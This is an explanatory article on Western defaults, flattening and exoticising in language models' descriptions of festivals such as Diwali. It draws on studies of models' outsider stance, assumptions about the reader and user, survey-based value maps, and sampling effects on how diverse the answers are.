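# How language models describe festivals, yoga and other non-Western practices

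## Festivals, yoga and how a language model comes to describe them

A language model is a computer program that responds to text with text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let anyone use one by typing a message. People ask chatbots about traditional practices, such as what happens at Diwali, how a wedding ritual is performed or where yoga comes from. Models are now also built into search engines, online courses and travel planners, so Qadri and colleagues (2025), in *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, expect them to shape how people learn about the world's cultures.

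Every answer a language model gives about a practice takes some point of view and assumes some reader. Researchers have asked whether those choices lean Western (towards North America and Western Europe) and whether the answers distort practices from elsewhere. Much of the best evidence comes from India. Most published studies tested models that their makers have since replaced, so the findings may not hold for the chatbots of December 2026.

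People dispute yoga's history and ownership, which creates separate problems. Diwali, the festival of lamps, is an easier example of how the choices arise.

### From training text to an answer

Developers build a model in two stages. During pretraining, they run a very large collection of text through it and adjust its billions of internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. After this stage, a model will probably give "Rama" a high probability following the words "Diwali marks the return of", because such sentences usually continue that way. But it would continue a forum quarrel as readily as an encyclopedia entry. So in the second stage, post-training, developers train it on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers until it responds the way they want, usually with a polite, well-organised reply of moderate length.

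The prompt is everything the model receives before it starts to write: the user's question, the earlier conversation, instructions from the developer that the user does not see, and any web pages the chatbot has fetched. The model then writes its description of Diwali, for example, one word at a time rather than looking up a finished entry. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next word, and the software picks one. The choice usually involves chance, so two people who type the same question can get different answers.

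A language model gives the user a single text. Shahid (2026), in *Computational Orientalism*, contrasts this text, which has an authoritative tone and no attribution, with a ranked list of sources that a reader could weigh. Many chatbots now attach links, but the text above them still gives only one version. Das, Kundu and colleagues (2026) interviewed fifteen Bangladeshi Hindus for *Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation*. One interviewee said that people used to go to a scholar or consult several books, and now "you just type a question and get an instant answer".

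A model could match the proportions of different stories in its training text and still tell each reader only one of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that six in ten texts about Diwali tell the story of Rama and two in ten the story of Krishna. A model that reproduced those proportions would tell six readers in ten about Rama and two about Krishna. A reader learns of several versions only if the answer includes several, which makes it longer. Which version a model gives most often depends partly on its training text, and Plum, Lutgen and colleagues (2025) note in *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* that a model is far more likely to have encountered Christmas than Diwali in training.

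### The versions of Diwali

The name comes from "Deepavali", a row of lights. The main night usually falls on the new moon of the Hindu month of Kartik, in October or November; in 2026 it was 8 November. Deepa Bharath of the Associated Press, in ABC News' *What is Diwali, the Festival of Lights, and how is it celebrated?* (2026), puts the number of people who celebrate it above one billion. They do not all celebrate the same thing. A scholar of Asian religion, writing for the World Economic Forum (2021), noted that many stories explain what the festival commemorates. India's Press Information Bureau, in *A Glowing Recognition* (2025), needed eight entries to list the popular legends when UNESCO added Deepavali to its list of intangible cultural heritage. The main versions are these:

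| Version | Where, or among whom | What people mark |
|---|---|---|
| Rama's return | Northern India above all | Rama, his wife Sita and his brother Lakshmana reach home after 14 years of exile and the defeat of the demon king Ravana |
| Lakshmi worship | Northern India; trading communities of Gujarat and Rajasthan | The goddess of wealth visits homes with lamps burning |
| Defeat of Narakasura | Southern India | Krishna defeats a demon who had imprisoned women; many people take a warm oil bath early in the morning |
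| Kali Puja | Bengal, Odisha, Assam, Bangladesh | Worship of the goddess Kali |
| King Bali's return | Maharashtra | The visit of a just and generous king |
| Jain Diwali | Jains | Mahavira, the last of their great teachers, attains nirvana |
| Bandi Chhor Divas | Sikhs | Guru Hargobind's release from Mughal imprisonment |
| Tihar | Nepal | Five days that honour crows, dogs, cows, oxen and the bond between siblings, with worship of Lakshmi among them |

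The rows overlap. A family in Delhi may tell its children about Rama to explain the lamps, then pray to Lakshmi for the coming year. The stories also vary from one telling to the next. *How Diwali changes shape across India* retells a version in which Krishna's companion Satyabhama strikes down the demon and Krishna takes the credit. The same essay describes northern Diwali as centring "increasingly" on Rama, so the version that foreigners are most likely to have heard of has been becoming more prominent.

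People who write short accounts leave things out too. The Press Information Bureau has no entry for the Sikh observance or for Nepal. The ABC News article covers Hindus, Jains, Sikhs and Buddhists and omits Kali Puja and Tihar, but includes Disney World, Times Square and a Bollywood boat party in Vancouver. It would be unfair to expect a chatbot's account to be more complete than one a religion reporter writes in several hundred words.

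### What a hundred words leave out

The following answer is invented, and it runs to exactly 100 words:

> Diwali, the festival of lights, is one of the most important Hindu festivals and stands for the victory of light over darkness. It falls in October or November and lasts five days. Families clean their homes, light oil lamps called diyas, draw rangoli patterns at the door, wear new clothes and share sweets. The lamps mark Lord Rama's return to Ayodhya after fourteen years of exile and his victory over the demon king Ravana. On the main night, many people pray to Lakshmi, the goddess of wealth, and set off fireworks. Jains and Sikhs celebrate Diwali too.

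The answer is decent, and a fact-checker would probably pass every sentence. But it gives only Rama's story and doesn't connect it to a place, so a reader can't tell that people in Chennai or Kolkata would explain the night differently. The sentence on Jains and Sikhs is arguably the most misleading, because its placement suggests that they too are celebrating Rama's homecoming. The explanations of "diyas" and Lakshmi suit someone who has never attended the festival but wouldn't help a user who wants to know when to start the evening prayer. The answer also leaves out the smoke from the fireworks and the gambling that ABC News calls a popular tradition.

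The answer can be corrected with a few extra words, up to a point. Adding "In northern India" takes three words. Adding "In the south the lamps recall Krishna's defeat of the demon Naraka; in Bengal the night belongs to Kali" takes nineteen, two fewer than the answer uses for cleaning, lamps, patterns, clothes and sweets. Covering all eight rows of the table would leave about twelve words for each row and none for what people do on the day.

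### Three faults and a default

Flattening means presenting one version of a varied practice as the whole of it. For example, a model might write, "Diwali celebrates Rama's return to Ayodhya." The sentence is true as a generalization that allows exceptions, like "Germans drink beer," but a newcomer will infer that it describes all of Diwali. Checking sentences one by one will therefore not detect flattening; someone has to compare the answer with the range of versions that exist.

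Qadri and colleagues call this erasure by simplification, a one-dimensional view of a rich culture, and separate it from erasure by omission, where a culture does not appear at all. According to *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026), a review of such definitions, the group looked for simplification in the themes of model-written descriptions of cities. They looked for omission in travel recommendations, and counted a country as barely represented if it appeared in fewer than 10% of answers. Plum and colleagues cite an everyday example from a set of test questions. A model asked which utensils Chinese people usually use might always answer "chopsticks", when spoons and forks are also correct depending on the meal.

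A misstatement is a false claim about a practice, such as a wrong ritual, object, date or place. An invented example is "Diwali falls on the full moon of Kartik." Diwali falls on the new moon, which a calendar can confirm. Such an error could easily arise because a separate festival, Dev Deepavali, does fall on the full moon. A small change of wording can turn a flattening into a misstatement. "Hindus worship Lakshmi on Diwali night" is a flattening, but "All Hindus worship Lakshmi on Diwali night" is false, because some worship Kali instead, at Kali Puja.

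Romanticising, or exoticising, makes a practice seem more picturesque, mystical or timeless than it is to those who live with it. An invented example is "As dusk falls, a million trembling flames awaken the ancient soul of India", which leaves out ordinary tasks such as scrubbing the kitchen and queuing for sweets. Software that scores tone would rate the sentence as very positive. Shahid argues that tests of tone therefore miss the problem, because they measure whether the words are kind, and a kind sentence can still portray a people as outside ordinary life. Flowery language is only weak evidence that an author is foreign. India's Press Information Bureau ends its own document by referring to the festival's "timeless principles".

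The default perspective is the point of view, values and imagined reader that a model adopts when the prompt names none. An invented example is "Diwali is a bit like Christmas: families gather, exchange gifts and cover their houses in lights." This sentence is written for a reader who knows Christmas but not Diwali. It takes an outsider stance, which means describing the culture from outside, while a writer with an insider stance would write as someone who shares it. A default perspective is not a fault in itself, since an answer has to address somebody. Plum and colleagues similarly argue that bias need not be negative, because all language puts the world in some perspective and users sometimes need a model to take a particular culture's point of view. A harder question is whether the model adopts the same perspective whoever is asking.

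### Said's *Orientalism*

Several attempts to measure these faults build on *Orientalism* (1978), the literary scholar Edward Said's book about European writing on Asia and the Middle East. Said argued that scholars, novelists and colonial officials had together created "the Orient", a place of romance and exotic beings that was almost a European invention, and that their writing helped Europe rule the actual places. His example is Flaubert, whose encounter with the Egyptian courtesan Kuchuk Hanem gave readers a lasting model of the Oriental woman, in which he spoke for her and she never spoke about herself. Said warned that Orientalism was more than a set of lies that the truth would dispel, because its strength lay in its consistency and the institutions behind it. A standard criticism comes from the Syrian philosopher Sadik Jalal al-'Azm (1981), in *Orientalism and orientalism in reverse*.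 He objected that Said sometimes dates Orientalism to modern European expansion but sometimes traces it back to Homer, which makes distorting other peoples a permanent habit of the European mind. Al-'Azm thought this second account strengthened the fixed division between East and West that Said had set out to demolish.

Shahid turned Said's argument into a score with seven dimensions, each rated from 0 to 3. One covers treating a region as a uniform whole, which is close to flattening, and another covers exoticising. In 280 conversations about the Middle East, GPT-4 averaged 1.73 and Falcon3-7B-Instruct, a smaller model from Abu Dhabi, averaged 2.18. The most useful finding for Diwali is that in 87.9% of GPT-4's conversations, the grader found text that acknowledged diversity and then generalised anyway, along the lines of "of course there is enormous diversity, but generally speaking". If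 that holds for festivals, adding "traditions vary by region" to an answer may change very little.

This condition has not been established. Shahid's printed examples are about politics and society, and both models are old. The grader was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and there was no formal measure of agreement between independent human graders. Al-'Azm's objection also applies here, because sorting ideas into Western and non-Western with a scoring guide presupposes that division.

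### What a poor answer costs

The position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) names three kinds of damage: models can distort marginalised cultures, spread misinformation about their practices, and work less well for some users than for others.

A teacher who bases a school assembly on the invented answer above will tell pupils from Tamil and Bengali families a story about their festival that may differ from the one they hear at home. Other answers can mislead readers more seriously. When one of the people Das and colleagues interviewed asked a chatbot about caste, it answered that caste rests on "qualities and duties". He called this an idealistic, textbook answer and said that people in Bangladesh do not experience caste that way. A reader with no other source would mistake an inherited hierarchy for a sensible division of labour.

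The same man asked an image generator for pictures of different castes and got a man in a *pagri*, headwear he had never seen on a Brahmin in Bangladesh. The generator had misdescribed a community by using another region's customs, not a Western template. A different participant, troubled by a pale-skinned image of Rama, feared that people would in time accept such versions as authentic. Fifteen interviews, held between June 2024 and April 2026, can show that these things happen and why they hurt people, but not how often they happen. The interviews also record benefits, such as one man using a chatbot to learn what is in certain scriptures that caste rules forbid him to touch.

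Some users also get worse service. A Bengali Hindu woman asked ChatGPT about Ramthakur, a Bengali saint, and received an answer about the god Rama. Similarly, if someone in Kathmandu asks how to prepare for the second day of the festival, an answer about Krishna and Narakasura won't help, because people in Nepal garland dogs that day. Adding "in Nepal" to the question may well fix it, but then the people whose festival differs from the default have to notice the mistake and do the extra work.

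## Whose point of view a model takes when none is given

Here is an invented sentence about weddings: "In India, many couples still marry someone their parents have chosen, but young people are increasingly free to follow their hearts." The speaker is an outsider, since few people would describe their own cousins this way, and the imagined reader has never been to such a wedding. The words "still" and "free" imply that choosing one's own partner is better and that every society is moving toward it. A bride might say of the same custom, "Our parents introduced us, and we had a month to say no."

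A default perspective has three parts that can vary independently: the speaker, the imagined reader and the assumed values. For example, a priest who writes a leaflet for tourists is an insider addressing outsiders. Researchers have mostly measured the parts separately, with different methods and different models.

### The speaker: interviews in ten countries

*InsideOut* (Wan, Chen and Chang, 2025) tests whose point of view models take by having them write interviews. The researchers, at the University of California, Los Angeles, asked each model to play a journalist and write a complete script of questions and answers. A typical prompt asks for "on-the-ground interviews" about Indian cultures in India with Priya, a 30-year-old dancer. The prompt does not mention where the journalist comes from, so the questions in the script show the model's default point of view.

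The researchers wrote four versions of the request and combined them with four names, five ages and five occupations, making 400 prompts for each country. They did this for ten countries (the United States, Mexico, Cuba, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, the United Arab Emirates, Zambia and Papua New Guinea), for a total of 4,000 prompts. They ran the prompts on the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o and on four small models that anyone can download: Llama 3.1 8B from Meta, Mistral 7B from the French company Mistral, and two Chinese models, Qwen2.5 7B and DeepSeek 7B.

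Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, was the model judge, a language model that grades or classifies another model's output. For each script, it gave a yes-or-no answer to whether the interviewer's language suggested that they were not part of the interviewee's culture. A "yes" counted as an outsider stance.

Wan and colleagues turned these verdicts into three metrics:

- The cultural externality percentage is the share of a country's scripts in which the journalist is an outsider.
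- The cultural alignment gap is the average of that share over the other nine countries, minus the share for the United States.
- The cultural perspective deviation is the standard deviation of all ten shares, which shows how unevenly a model treats the countries without singling one out.

GPT-4o wrote an outsider journalist into 6.50% of its American scripts. For the other nine countries, the share ranged from 42.22% for China to 72.53% for Papua New Guinea and averaged 58.22%, which is 51.72 points above the American share. The standard deviation across all ten countries is 18.93 points, but it would be only about 10 without the United States.

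The other models show the same broad pattern. The table gives the percentage of scripts with an outsider journalist for four of the ten countries, and the gap in points:

| Model | United States | India | China | Papua New Guinea | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.50 | 50.91 | 42.22 | 72.53 | 51.72 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.71 | 20.63 | 46.44 | 84.97 | 52.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.24 | 18.86 | 44.80 | 86.59 | 44.03 |
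| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.73 | 39.48 | 48.88 | 94.02 | 38.94 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 21.01 | 47.69 | 51.61 | 79.19 | 39.21 |

The scripts also differ in what people talk about. Wan and colleagues looked for words that are much more common in one country's scripts than in the others. They found "inclusion", "individualism" and "systemic" for the United States; "filial", "piety", "dragon" and "lantern" for China; and "feathers", "headdresses" and "tribes" for Papua New Guinea. The American words are about social ideas, while the others are mostly about traditional culture. Some of this difference is unavoidable, since a script about China will probably mention dragons more often than one about Zambia.

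### Doubts about the American insider

Qwen2.5, which a Chinese company built, wrote an outsider journalist in 45% of its Chinese scripts but in 19% of its Indian ones. Its Indian share is slightly below DeepSeek's share for the United States. The Indian figures therefore do not fit a simple split in which models write as insiders about the West and as outsiders about everywhere else.

But the low Indian figures may be unreliable. Wan and colleagues later reran the models on a random subset of 50 prompts per country, as a baseline for testing remedies. Qwen2.5's Indian share rose from 18.86% to 47.37%, and Mistral's from 20.63% to 41.30%. With 50 prompts, chance would typically move Qwen2.5's share by only five or six points, so a 28-point rise suggests that something else differed between the runs. The American share was the lowest of the ten for every model in both runs, so that result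 is much more reliable than the benchmark's results for India.

Wan and colleagues describe the outsider stance as one that models take towards "non-Western cultures", but the United States is the only Western country on their list. They report randomly drawing two countries from each of five continents, yet the list has four countries from Asia and only one, Russia, from Europe. The default point of view is American if models also write outsider journalists for Germany and France, and Western if they write insiders there, but the published figures don't show which they do.

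A more basic doubt is whether the task itself invites an outsider's point of view. A journalist can reasonably be an outsider, and one version of the prompt casts the model as a "news correspondent" reporting on a country's cultures, which sounds like a foreign posting. The scripts are also in English, and an English-speaking reporter is probably a local in Ohio but a visitor in Shanghai. Language can't be the whole explanation, though. GPT-4o still wrote the reporter as an outsider in 60% of scripts for Zambia and 73% for Papua New Guinea, where English is also an official language.

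Good interviewers also ask about things they already know, for the sake of the audience. "What does this festival mean to your family?" could come from a stranger or a neighbour, and the judge, o4-mini, had no definition of an outsider. Two students who labelled 100 scripts reached a kappa of 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Adding the judge's verdicts gave 0.53, which is moderate agreement. Random errors alone would not create a gap of 50 points, but errors that differ between cultures could. For example, the judge might label "How do you celebrate the Lunar New Year?" as an outsider's question but find no particular point of view in "How do you celebrate Thanksgiving?" The students saw only about ten scripts per country, too few to rule this out.

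Wan and colleagues define fairness as consistency, so a model that made every interviewer an outsider would count as fair. Their remedies mostly narrow the gap by making the American interviewers outsiders too.

### The same question without a journalist

In *Not What, But How*, Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026) tested the stance models take when they answer as ordinary assistants. They collected 376,350 questions from 57 Reddit forums, each tied to one of seven countries: India, China, the Philippines, the United States, South Korea, Russia or Turkey. Three downloadable models answered every question: Llama 3.1 8B, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Mistral's Ministral 3 14B.

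All three models mostly answered as outsiders, even though 36,915 of the questions came from American forums. Ministral took an insider stance 11 percentage points more often than the other two. A chatbot answering in its own voice apparently seldom says "we", whoever is asking. The American insider view in Wan and colleagues' scripts may therefore arise because invented characters are speaking. Someone who asks a chatbot about Diwali is more likely to get an outsider's description than an insider's, and the same may be true of someone who asks about Thanksgiving. Pawar and colleagues warn against comparing countries directly, because people on each forum ask about different things.

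The judge that Pawar and colleagues used, Llama 3.1 8B, also needs some scrutiny. Wan and colleagues had tried it as a judge and rejected it because its agreement with their two students was -0.16, worse than chance. Pawar and colleagues gave it a definition of an insider and worked examples, which seem to have helped, since two human checkers accepted nearly all its outsider labels. One checker also accepted every insider label, but the other accepted only three-quarters. The judge may also have labelled some answers as insider because they were sympathetic. Answers with an insider label were more likely to show empathy or validation, and a phrase such as "I understand how frustrating that is" can count both as empathy and as a sign of an insider.

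### The imagined reader

A writer's explanations show which readers the writer has in mind, as the explanation of "diyas" did in the invented Diwali answer. *Fabula* (2026), a study of a storytelling assistant, quotes an author of South Asian origin who described asking "am I imagining a South Asian audience that reads English" or an American or European one. The author added that the American market expects sparer prose. Other writers in the study complained that characters they hadn't described came out white and middle class, with Western names.

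Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *CULTURE-GEN*, made an early attempt to count the signs of an imagined reader. They asked GPT-4, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B to complete prompts such as "My neighbor is Algerian. For dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat". They collected 100 completions for each combination of 110 countries and regions and eight topics, including food, clothing and music.

Li and colleagues then counted two kinds of marker. One is the word "traditional" or the name of the culture, as in "traditional Algerian cuisine". The other is an explanation in parentheses, as in "harira (a rich lentil soup)". A completion such as "couscous and Merguez sausages" has neither. They reasoned that "traditional" sets a culture apart from a modern norm, and that the parentheses imply a reader who doesn't know the dish.

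Nearly all of GPT-4's completions about clothing in African-Islamic, Central Asian and South Asian countries had a marker of the first kind. Parentheses were rarest for English-speaking, Western European and East Asian countries. Li and colleagues concluded that the models divide the world into an in-group that includes their users and an out-group that their users don't know.

The regional pattern doesn't fully fit that conclusion. Mistral 7B's completions contained many markers overall for East Asian countries, but East Asia was among the regions with the fewest explanations. Latin American countries were among the least marked, along with English-speaking and Nordic ones. A model might well write as if its reader knows sushi and tacos but not harira, and such a reader could live in many places. Li and colleagues caution against reducing everything to West and East.

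Their prompt probably adds to the effect. Saying "My neighbor is Algerian" just before mentioning dinner implies that the nationality matters to the menu, and "traditional Algerian cuisine" is a natural response. The count also includes the culture's name, so it cannot show how often the word "traditional" appeared by itself. When a separate test left the nationality out, the items that GPT-4 and Mistral 7B produced overlapped most with those they linked to Western European, English-speaking and Nordic countries.

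Another way to identify the reader a model's answers imply is to check whom they suit. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) had GPT-4o answer questions that left out important facts about the user. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then rated, from 1 to 5, how relevant each answer would be to different kinds of people. The answers were rated most relevant to people from Western cultures, people with high incomes, and young or middle-aged adults. These ratings were mainly a model's simulated judgments, though human raters also scored answers to 75 questions.

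### What a name gives away

A model given some information about the user can make the opposite mistake and infer too much from it. Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Presumed Cultural Identity* using first names, which chatbots often have. According to an OpenAI analysis they cite, a user's name is the fact ChatGPT most commonly stores about them.

Researchers took 900 names, 30 from each of 30 countries, and put "My name is" and the name before questions about food, clothing, traditions and rituals. They gave these prompts to four downloadable models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Nemo, Aya Expanse 32B and a small DeepSeek model. Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, labelled whether each answer leaned towards a particular culture, and its labels matched human labels 95% of the time. To isolate the effect of the name, the researchers subtracted the rate at which answers leaned towards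 the same culture when the prompt contained no name.

For Korean and Russian names, Llama's answers leaned towards the matching culture about 40 to 50 percentage points more often than with no name. Across the four models, the average rate of such answers rose from 7.1% to 12.1% for clothing questions and from 6.1% to 9.8% for tradition questions. These averages are low because many combinations of name and country had little effect. A minority of names produced most of the cultural presumptions. With Irish, Brazilian and Filipino names, some models' answers were less specific to those countries than with no name. A smaller test of GPT-4o-mini gave similar results.

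Guessing a user's culture from their name can go wrong when several countries share the name. Answers to someone called Maria leaned towards Mexico 11.5% of the time, the United States 9.1%, Italy 9.0% and Portugal 0.8%. Answers to Jun leaned towards Japan 19.5% of the time and the Philippines 2.8%. A Filipino called Jun who asks what to wear to a wedding could easily get advice about kimonos. Presumptions were especially strong when the prompt included a name and the question contained the word "tradition", which is a problem for people asking about festivals.

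Guessing a user's culture from their name can sometimes make an answer more useful. A user called Priya who asks about Diwali may be glad not to have a diya explained to her. But she could just as easily be a Christian from Kerala or a Londoner who has never lit one, and the model doesn't tell her that it has guessed. Pawar and colleagues recommend that models state their assumptions so that users can correct them.

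In their baseline, where the prompt gave no name, the answers leaned most often towards Japanese and Indian items, which also complicates the idea of a Western default. Perhaps the models answer as if for a reader anywhere who wants variety, or for a Western reader who would find these suggestions interesting. The judge may also have affected the result, since it could easily label a kimono as Japanese but not link jeans to any culture.

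### Values on a map

Researchers usually study a model's values by giving it a survey written for people. The best-known version uses a map by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, which is based on ten survey questions about topics such as happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, the importance of God, national pride, and whether abortion and homosexuality are ever justifiable.

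Each country is represented by its average answers to ten questions. A statistical method called principal component analysis combines these averages into two weighted sums that preserve as much of the difference between countries as possible, and the two sums are the country's coordinates. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance and taking part in public life. The vertical axis runs from traditional values to secular and rational ones. To place a model, a researcher tells it to answer as an average human being, asks it the ten questions and applies the same weights to its answers.

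In *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024) placed five GPT models on a cultural map of 107 countries. The models were near English-speaking and Protestant European countries, which the researchers attributed to the training text. This account of the study comes from *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* by Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), who repeated the exercise to find out how reliable the coordinates are.

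Nguyen and Ahmad tested twelve models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, several Chinese models and AceGPT, a model built for Arabic. They asked each question in 30 ways by combining neutral, friendly and combative instructions with ten descriptions of the person answering. They also repeated one wording ten times to see how much the answer changed by chance.

From this they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question. They added the spread of a model's answers across repetitions to the spread across wordings, then divided the sum by the spread between different models' average answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's answers vary by 0.4 when someone repeats the question and by 0.8 when someone rewords it, while the models' averages vary by 1.0. The ratio is 1.2, and a single run of the survey can't reliably distinguish that model from the others.

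The ratio was above 1 for 49 (42%) of the 117 model-question pairs that gave usable results. A change of tone alone moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its original answer in 25 of 29 rewordings, though usually only slightly. Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer about homosexuality or abortion, and AceGPT refused the question on national pride, so neither could be placed on the map.

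The models still leaned Western. All ten that Nguyen and Ahmad could place fell in the self-expression half of the map, and GPT-4o was close to the position in the 2024 study. But positions within that half varied widely. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini were about three units apart, further than any change of tone moved a model.

Nguyen and Ahmad argue that the finding has less to do with training text than with the survey, which asks ten questions in English and allows only a number or a category as an answer. They point out that Qwen models, trained on a lot of Chinese text, also landed on the self-expression side. This fairly challenges the idea that a model takes on the values of the country where it was built. Training text could still be the cause, because a Chinese model may also learn from large amounts of English, and the researchers asked every question in English.

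Their ratio compares noise with the differences between models, not with the differences between countries. If all twelve models gave the same Swedish answer, the differences between them would shrink and the ratio would rise, even though their shared position would be clear. A high ratio is therefore a good reason to doubt that one model is more Western than another, but a weaker reason to doubt a lean that they share.

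Other surveys also suggest that models share a cultural lean, though its boundaries are unclear. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) asked models to answer as a "typical person". Their answers fell in the Catholic European part of the map rather than the Protestant or English-speaking part, and naming a country moved them only part of the way toward that country's position. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023) compared a model's answers directly with national polls. The closest matches were the United States, Canada, Australia and some countries in Europe and South America.

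Even a perfectly reliable map would not show how a model describes festivals, because none of the ten questions concerns that. A model could answer questions about abortion as a typical Swede would and still write a sensible paragraph on Kali Puja. In descriptions, what a model treats as too normal to need a label is a more relevant sign of its values. Shahid includes this among the seven dimensions of the Orientalism score, rating whether a model presents Western ways of analysing a subject as universal and others as local peculiarities.

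In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models for Cultural Commonsense* (2024), researchers showed models statements that are true everywhere and asked which country each one described. The models chose the United States 6.8 times as often as Kenya. The question has no right answer, and the researchers discarded replies that named no country on their list, including those that correctly said the statement was universal. Still, a model with no default country should have spread its guesses more evenly.

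### Is a Western reader a reasonable guess?

A defender of the default could point out that the user wrote in English without naming a place, and that many people who write in English live in Western countries. Someone who asks "What is Diwali?" has probably never celebrated it. An Indian reader can read past an explanation of a diya in two seconds, but other readers could be confused without one.

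The argument is sound for "What is Diwali?", but mainly because the wording suggests a newcomer, whatever the language or country. The person asking could be a Muslim child in Indonesia. "Can I do Lakshmi puja before sunset?" suggests someone preparing to perform the ritual, and a model that begins by explaining who Lakshmi is fails to use the best clue in the prompt. The use of English is a weaker clue. Forums about India supplied 194,986 of the questions in the Reddit collection, more than half. The researchers chose the forums, so this figure can't be used to estimate who uses chatbots, but many people in India evidently ask questions in English.

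If writing in English justified the default, the default should disappear in other languages. Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Location Not Found* with 44 questions whose answers depend on where the user lives, such as the emergency phone number or the legal drinking age. They asked the questions in 12 languages, including Hindi, Indonesian and Korean, and tested 32 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

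Some American answers are also correct elsewhere. The drinking age is 21 in Indonesia too. The researchers therefore calculated that, outside English, the American answer would appear 26% of the time if models favoured no country. It appeared in 50% of responses. One model, asked in French when the constitution was signed, gave the date of the American constitution.

The excess of American answers is less serious than its size suggests. In 17.5% of responses, the model gave a correct local answer and added the American one, which does little harm to, say, a Korean user asking for a dialling code. The American answer replaced the local one in 6.5%. On leisure and culture questions, the excess over the expected rate was only 7 points, compared with 24 overall. Models showed a different bias on those questions, favouring the more populous of the countries that share a language. If the same holds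 for festivals, an American point of view would be the smaller problem, and a question in Spanish about the Day of the Dead would tend to get Mexico's version even when the user is in Guatemala.

The defence also covers only part of the default perspective. A guess about the reader can justify explaining unfamiliar words, but not the values in the wedding sentence, because a reader in Leeds who wants to know how arranged marriages work doesn't need "still" or "free". Asking for neutrality may not remove such leanings either. *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models* (2026) compared three models' "neutral" descriptions of street scenes with descriptions written from named cultural viewpoints. The neutral descriptions differed more from those written from many non-Western viewpoints than from those written from the nearest viewpoint.

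If a model always makes the guess that suits most users, it will fail the same minority every time. *LUCid* (2026), a study of personalised assistants, found that models without information about the user gave American or Western answers to questions that depend on location, instead of asking where the user was. Its main criticism is that the models don't disclose this assumption, so users outside the assumed group get no sign that the answer was meant for someone else. The study suggests that models should either state the uncertainty or give several answers.

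Both suggestions have drawbacks. Few people want to answer a question about themselves before learning what Diwali is. Lists can reintroduce the default, since Mor-Lan and colleagues found that models that offered more answers also included the American one more often. For festivals, naming the region may work better, because it tells readers whose custom the model is describing and requires no information about them.

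Users can also state their location, which usually gets them the local answer. Mor-Lan and colleagues tried this with prompts that named the country. Among the models that were right more than 70% of the time, the more accurate ones gave the American answer in a larger share of their mistakes.

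## How many versions of a practice become one

India has 28 states, so even when a user asks about weddings "in India", the model has to select whose wedding to describe. Starting with the most common custom is reasonable in any single answer, but across thousands of answers, that custom can appear in a far larger share of descriptions than of actual weddings.

### How a majority turns into everyone

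Imagine an invented town where 60% of weddings begin with a procession, 30% with a shared meal and 10% with a boat trip. Suppose a model has learned these proportions perfectly, and many people ask it how a wedding there begins. What they read depends on how the software picks from the model's probabilities. The table gives the percentage of readers who would get each custom:

| How the software picks | Procession | Meal | Boat trip |
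|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion (temperature 1) | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 78 | 20 | 2 |
| Always the likeliest | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Temperature is a setting that controls how random the choice is. The software raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, this means squaring each probability, so 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing each by their total of 0.46 gives the middle row. The boat trip is part of one wedding in ten but appears in only about one answer in fifty, even though the model's original probabilities match the town's weddings exactly.

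Real models generate words rather than whole customs, so an early word such as "temple" makes a priest and a sacred fire more likely a few lines later. Post-training can also shift probability toward the most likely answers, which would exaggerate the majority even at a temperature of 1. The texts may also be unrepresentative, because the people who write about weddings online are not a fair sample of the people who get married. Comparing a model's answers with a census measures all of these effects together.

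### 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths

In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model released in 2023. They asked it for 500-word stories about birth, wedding and death rituals in four Indian states: Uttar Pradesh in the north, Tamil Nadu in the south, Odisha in the east and Rajasthan in the west. In half the prompts, they also asked it to mention the main characters' caste where relevant.

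Each request came in three versions. The baseline prompt asked for a story without including earlier answers. The implicit diversity prompt included the earlier stories and asked for "another" one, and the explicit diversity prompt asked for a "different" one. Each combination produced 100 stories, for a total of 7,200.

The researchers coded the stories by hand. They worked out the characters' religion from the gods, rites and places of worship, and looked up the castes in government lists. India's government recognises three disadvantaged groups (Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and Other Backward Classes) and calls everyone else "General". General castes have the highest social standing. The table compares the birth stories with figures from the 2011 census, in percent:

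| Group and state | Census | Baseline | "Another" | "Different" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General castes, Rajasthan | 27 | 70 | 16 | 27 |
| General castes, Odisha | 15 | 50 | 11 | 27 |
| General castes, Tamil Nadu | 5 | 52 | 12 | 27 |
| General castes, Uttar Pradesh | 20 | 76 | 73 | 65 |
| Hindus, Rajasthan | 88 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Hindus, Odisha | 94 | 100 | 79 | 85 |
| Hindus, Tamil Nadu | 87 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
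| Hindus, Uttar Pradesh | 80 | 98 | 95 | 100 |

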